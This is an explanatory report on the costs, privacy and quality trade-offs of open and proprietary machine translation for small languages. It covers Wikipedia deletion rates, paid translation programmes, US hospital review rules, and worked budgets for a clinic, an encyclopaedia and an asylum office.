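Mozilla chose local translation for privacy. Since September 2023, its Firefox browser has translated web pages on the user's own computer with small open models, so no company receives the text. The models grew out of Bergamot, an EU-funded project by Mozilla and several universities. The first release handled only nine languages, all European, while Google's service covered more than a hundred at the time.

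The European Commission has run its own translation service, eTranslation, since 2017. Commission staff have to translate confidential drafts between the EU's 24 official languages, and the Commission keeps the text on its own servers. Public administrations, universities, charities and small companies across the EU can use the service free. A town council that uses it also avoids the tender that a commercial contract might require. Outsiders generally can't download the models, so eTranslation is closer to a proprietary service than to an open model, even though a public body runs it.

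India's government has put more of its effort into models that others can reuse. Its Bhashini programme, launched in 2022, supports the collection of translated text and offers models from Indian institutes through a shared platform. Bhashini helped pay for the data behind IndicTrans2, which covers the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Its developers released the model for anyone to download, and Wikimedia now runs it in MinT, a service that India's government does not fund.

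Courts have also adopted machine translation, with people checking the output. India's Supreme Court began using translation software for its judgments in 2019. By December 2023, it had published about 31,000 translations in 16 languages. About 22,000 of these were in Hindi, which shows that a system can support many languages but produce relatively few translations in the smaller ones. The Superior Court of Orange County, California, built its document translation tool on Microsoft's proprietary cloud service.

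During the COVID-19 pandemic, CLEAR Global, formerly Translators without Borders, ran a chatbot in north-eastern Nigeria that answered health questions in Hausa, Kanuri and English. It avoided live translation by matching each question to an answer that people had prepared in advance. This method works only for questions that someone has foreseen, but it gave Kanuri speakers answers written by people, in a language that even recent open models have translated very badly.

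### Two projects by small teams

Carraro and four colleagues built a translation system for Nheengatu, which has been an official language of São Gabriel da Cachoeira, a Brazilian municipality of 52,000 people, since 2002. Researchers at IBM had trained an earlier system but never published the data or models, so the team could not build on them. Anyone can download the team's own models from Hugging Face, though most are for non-commercial use only.

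There is no evidence yet that speakers find the system useful. The team wrote to the Nheengatu language academy and got no answer, and it does not treat that silence as consent. It has designed a test in which paid speakers rate 75 items, but had no results when it published the paper. For now, it offers the system as help with reading and writing, and "never official translation". This caution is sensible because the IBM group found that automatic scores differed substantially from speakers' views of usefulness.

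The work can take years on a larger project such as AI-TraLow, a three-year programme that three Spanish institutions began in September 2025 with money from the Spanish government and the EU (Oliver, Melero and colleagues, *AI-TraLow*, 2026). It covers 23 Mayan languages, four minority languages of Spain, and Wolof, Amazigh and Pashto, which many migrants in Spain speak. The institutions plan to distil large models into ones that run on an ordinary desktop computer, and to release them after people have evaluated the translations.

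By May 2026, the project had scanned 29 Mayan dictionaries, commissioned translations of several test sets and developed a method for detecting machine-translated text. Detection matters because web text in small languages often comes from translation software, and a model trained on it would reproduce the software's mistakes. Oliver and colleagues do not list a finished translation system among the results so far. This isn't a sign of failure eight months into a three-year project, but a charity that needs Wolof or Mam translation this year can't count on the project to provide it.

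### When communities reject the output

Wikipedia's volunteer editors delete articles they consider unsuitable, so deletion rates give a rough measure of what the community will accept. From April to June 2024, editors deleted 4.7% of articles made with the Content Translation tool and 11.5% of other new articles, according to Neisler and Velaga's *Deletion statistics comparison*.

In some small languages the pattern was reversed, and editors deleted translated articles more often than others. Yiddish Wikipedia editors deleted 32 of 41 translated articles and 8 of 21 others. Swahili Wikipedia editors deleted 6 of 21 translated articles but fewer than 2% of the rest. In early 2023, Inuktitut Wikipedia editors deleted all 202 articles made with the tool.

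The low overall deletion rate doesn't prove that the translations are good. A translated article has an advantage because another Wikipedia has already accepted its subject. In the small languages, a single careless contributor could account for most of the deletions. The figures also combine drafts from all the translation services, so they can't show whether open models do better or worse than Google.

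Machine translation contributed to the closure of the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Kenneth Wehr, who ran the edition, asked for it to be closed in 2025. That September, *MIT Technology Review* reported that people who did not speak Greenlandic had filled it with machine translations. Developers train models on Wikipedia, so errors in these translations can end up in later translation systems.

#### Paying people to correct the drafts

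The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) pays people by the hour to translate Wikipedia articles. In *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), OKA's founder, who writes as 7804j, reports that 80 translators published 10,000 articles in three years, about half of them in Spanish and Portuguese. OKA started with conventional translation software and later switched to language models because they produced clearer drafts and handled complex sentences better. Translators then spent less time fixing awkward wording and more time checking facts and sources.

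In late 2025, OKA studied 119 articles translated across ten language pairs. The articles took 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours each. Translators changed 27% of the machine-written text before publication. About three-quarters of the corrections fixed problems the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original articles. Between 5% and 6% of the errors changed the meaning.

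Wikipedia's editors still found articles with invented citations, broken formatting and text that the translator had clearly not read. In the most serious case, a translator had added material that was not in the original and cited an unrelated page for it. OKA now tells its translators to leave out any sentence whose sources they haven't checked themselves. Editors introduced a "four strikes" rule for OKA translators who repeatedly publish bad translations.

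According to the founder, editors flagged serious problems in well under 1% of the articles. That figure includes only the problems someone noticed, and the founder has an interest in the project's reputation. The editing figures are still useful because they come from real work. At the $10 an hour assumed earlier, nine hours cost $90, while GPT-6 Luna would draft a 10,000-character article for less than a cent.

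### What a duty to check translations costs

Hospitals in the United States that receive federal money must have a person check many of their machine translations. Under the rule in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review the output in any of these cases:

- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
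- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A leaflet about doses would clearly need review under the rule, which was in force on 20 July 2026 and applies to open and proprietary models alike. The US health department describes machine translation as automated translation that is "text based and provides instant translations between various languages", according to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*. This description seems broad enough to include a general chat assistant.

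The US government is also weakening other protections for people who speak little English. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a new final rule under Title VI, a civil rights law. The health department will no longer use disparate impact, meaning harm to one group from a policy that looks neutral, to establish discrimination. Offering a form only in English is an example of such a policy. The Justice Department issued new guidance on language access in 2025. NILC's *Trump Administration's Attempts to Dismantle Language Access Do Not Erase Civil Rights* (2025), a commentary by an immigrants' rights group, argues that civil rights law still applies. The review requirement is in a separate regulation from the Title VI rule, but a hospital should check whether the department has amended that requirement since July.

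Research on hospital texts supports the requirement. In 2021, Taira and colleagues had native speakers judge Google's translations of common emergency-department instructions. The translations kept the meaning 94% of the time in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian. Google's system has changed since then, so the exact figures are out of date. But a hospital that had tested only Spanish would have badly underestimated the risk to Armenian patients.

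#### Review makes standard texts cheaper than individual ones

Suppose a hospital has a 500-word sheet on wound care. GPT-6 Luna translates it for about a tenth of a cent, and a review at $0.01 a word costs $5. If the hospital gives the sheet to 1,000 patients, the review costs half a cent per patient. If doctors instead write 1,000 individual letters of that length, the reviews cost $5,000. A hospital can therefore save far more by using standard texts where possible than by finding a cheaper model.

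Individual letters also cause delays. In an emergency, the rule lets a hospital rely briefly on an unqualified adult to interpret speech, but it has no such exception for machine-translated documents. A doctor who finishes discharge instructions at midnight needs a qualified translator on hand, a text that someone has already reviewed, or an interpreter to explain the instructions aloud. The hospital can use bilingual staff only if they are qualified, and it can't charge the patient for the service.

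### Three decisions

These examples use the late-2026 prices and the rates assumed earlier: $0.01 a word for checking, $0.04 for each revised word, and $2,000 a month for a fifth of an engineer's time.

#### An offline rural clinic

The clinic should translate its 200 leaflets with whichever API does best in its 150-passage test, working from a town with an internet connection. A Hausa speaker should then correct the translations and record them as audio. Health workers can carry the text and audio on their phones. They can also use Google Translate's offline Hausa for simple conversations, but shouldn't use it for doses.

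| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Machine translation with GPT-6 Luna | $0.29 |
| Test with three speakers | $200–470 |
| Checking 170,000 words | $1,700 |
| Revising 20% of the words | $1,360 |
| Total | About $3,260–3,530 |

API price changes are unlikely to reverse this choice. If the clinic paid Google's $20 instead of $0.29, the total cost would rise by less than 1%.

The API is the better choice if both models produce reasonably good Hausa, but a large difference in quality could favour a fine-tuned NLLB model. Fine-tuning would cost about $2,300, nearly all of it for an engineer's week, and revising every word of the leaflets would cost $6,800. The fine-tuned model would therefore have to reduce the share of words that need revision by about 34 percentage points to recover its cost. It could do that if the API's Hausa needed changes to 60% of the words and the fine-tuned model's only 20%.

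The offline app is easier to replace. Health workers should switch to Tether's free model if it made fewer major errors than the app in the clinic's test, by more than the margin of error.

For Kanuri, the clinic should pay a translator to do the few most important leaflets from scratch, unless a test shows that a system can produce usable drafts.

#### A volunteer encyclopaedia

Suppose volunteers translate 4,000 articles a month, each 10,000 characters long, for a total of 40 million characters. The text is public, so confidentiality doesn't matter. The language model API prices below include the Hausa token premium and assume thinking mode is off.

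| Option | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $12 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $235 |
| Google Cloud Translation | $800, or nothing if Google donates it |
| NLLB on an ordinary server, run by volunteers | $138 |
| The same server with a paid engineer | $2,138 |

The server could handle this volume with about a third of its estimated capacity, though editors might have to wait at busy times. The encyclopaedia should use GPT-6 Luna by default for languages it translates well, and run its own server only if it needs languages that no API handles and has volunteers to maintain the server. Editors should be able to switch between systems, as they can on Wikipedia.

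For languages that both systems cover, GPT-6 Luna's price would have to rise to about 12 times its current level before the volunteer-run server became cheaper. With a paid engineer, the server costs $53 per million characters, which is more than any API in the earlier price table costs with thinking mode off. The server would then be worth running only for its language coverage, or as a backup in case a donated service ends.

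A fairly small gain in quality would justify a better model. GPT-6.2 Sol costs about $224 a month more than Luna. If an hour of a translator's time is worth $10, Sol would cover the difference by saving 20 seconds per article, and OKA's translators spent nine hours on each. Saving volunteers' time wouldn't free up money in the budget, though, so the encyclopaedia would still have to find the extra funds. It could compare the two models on a few hundred articles, recording how long editors take and how much of the text they change.

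#### An asylum office

An asylum office should handle public notices and applicants' files separately. It can send public notices, such as one about meal times, to any good API. For applicants' files, it should run an open model on its own computer, such as TranslateGemma 27B or Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits, and retrieve similar past translations to guide the model. Staff can use the output to find the relevant parts of a file, but a qualified translator should check every passage that could affect a decision.

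A seemingly small translation error can harm an asylum claim. In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported that a US court had rejected an Afghan woman's claim because her written application didn't match her interviews. A translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in her account.

Keeping the files in-house costs more than using an API. Suppose the office translates 5 million characters a month, or about 830,000 words, and buys a $5,000 workstation that lasts three years. The workstation and the engineer's time would cost $2,139 a month, compared with less than $30 for GPT-6.2 Sol. If the local model's translations also needed revision in 10 percentage points more of the words, the extra revision would cost another $3,300 a month. The office would then pay about $5,400 a month more than with the API to keep its files confidential.

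A lower API price could not reverse the choice of a local model, because the API already costs almost nothing by comparison. Better API quality could reverse it only if the office's lawyers approved a contract that prevented the provider from storing the files, reading them or moving them abroad. With that approval, saving $5,400 a month would be a good reason to switch. An office in an EU country should also ask its lawyers about eTranslation, which is free and could replace the local model for languages it covers, such as Arabic and Ukrainian.

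The choice may differ by language. Moerman and colleagues describe a trade-off between quality and control over data, and their open model was far worse than Gemini at translating English into Tigrinya. Applicants' files mostly need translation into English, so the office should run its own test. If the local model's Tigrinya is too poor to use and the lawyers rule out an API, the office should send those files straight to a human translator.
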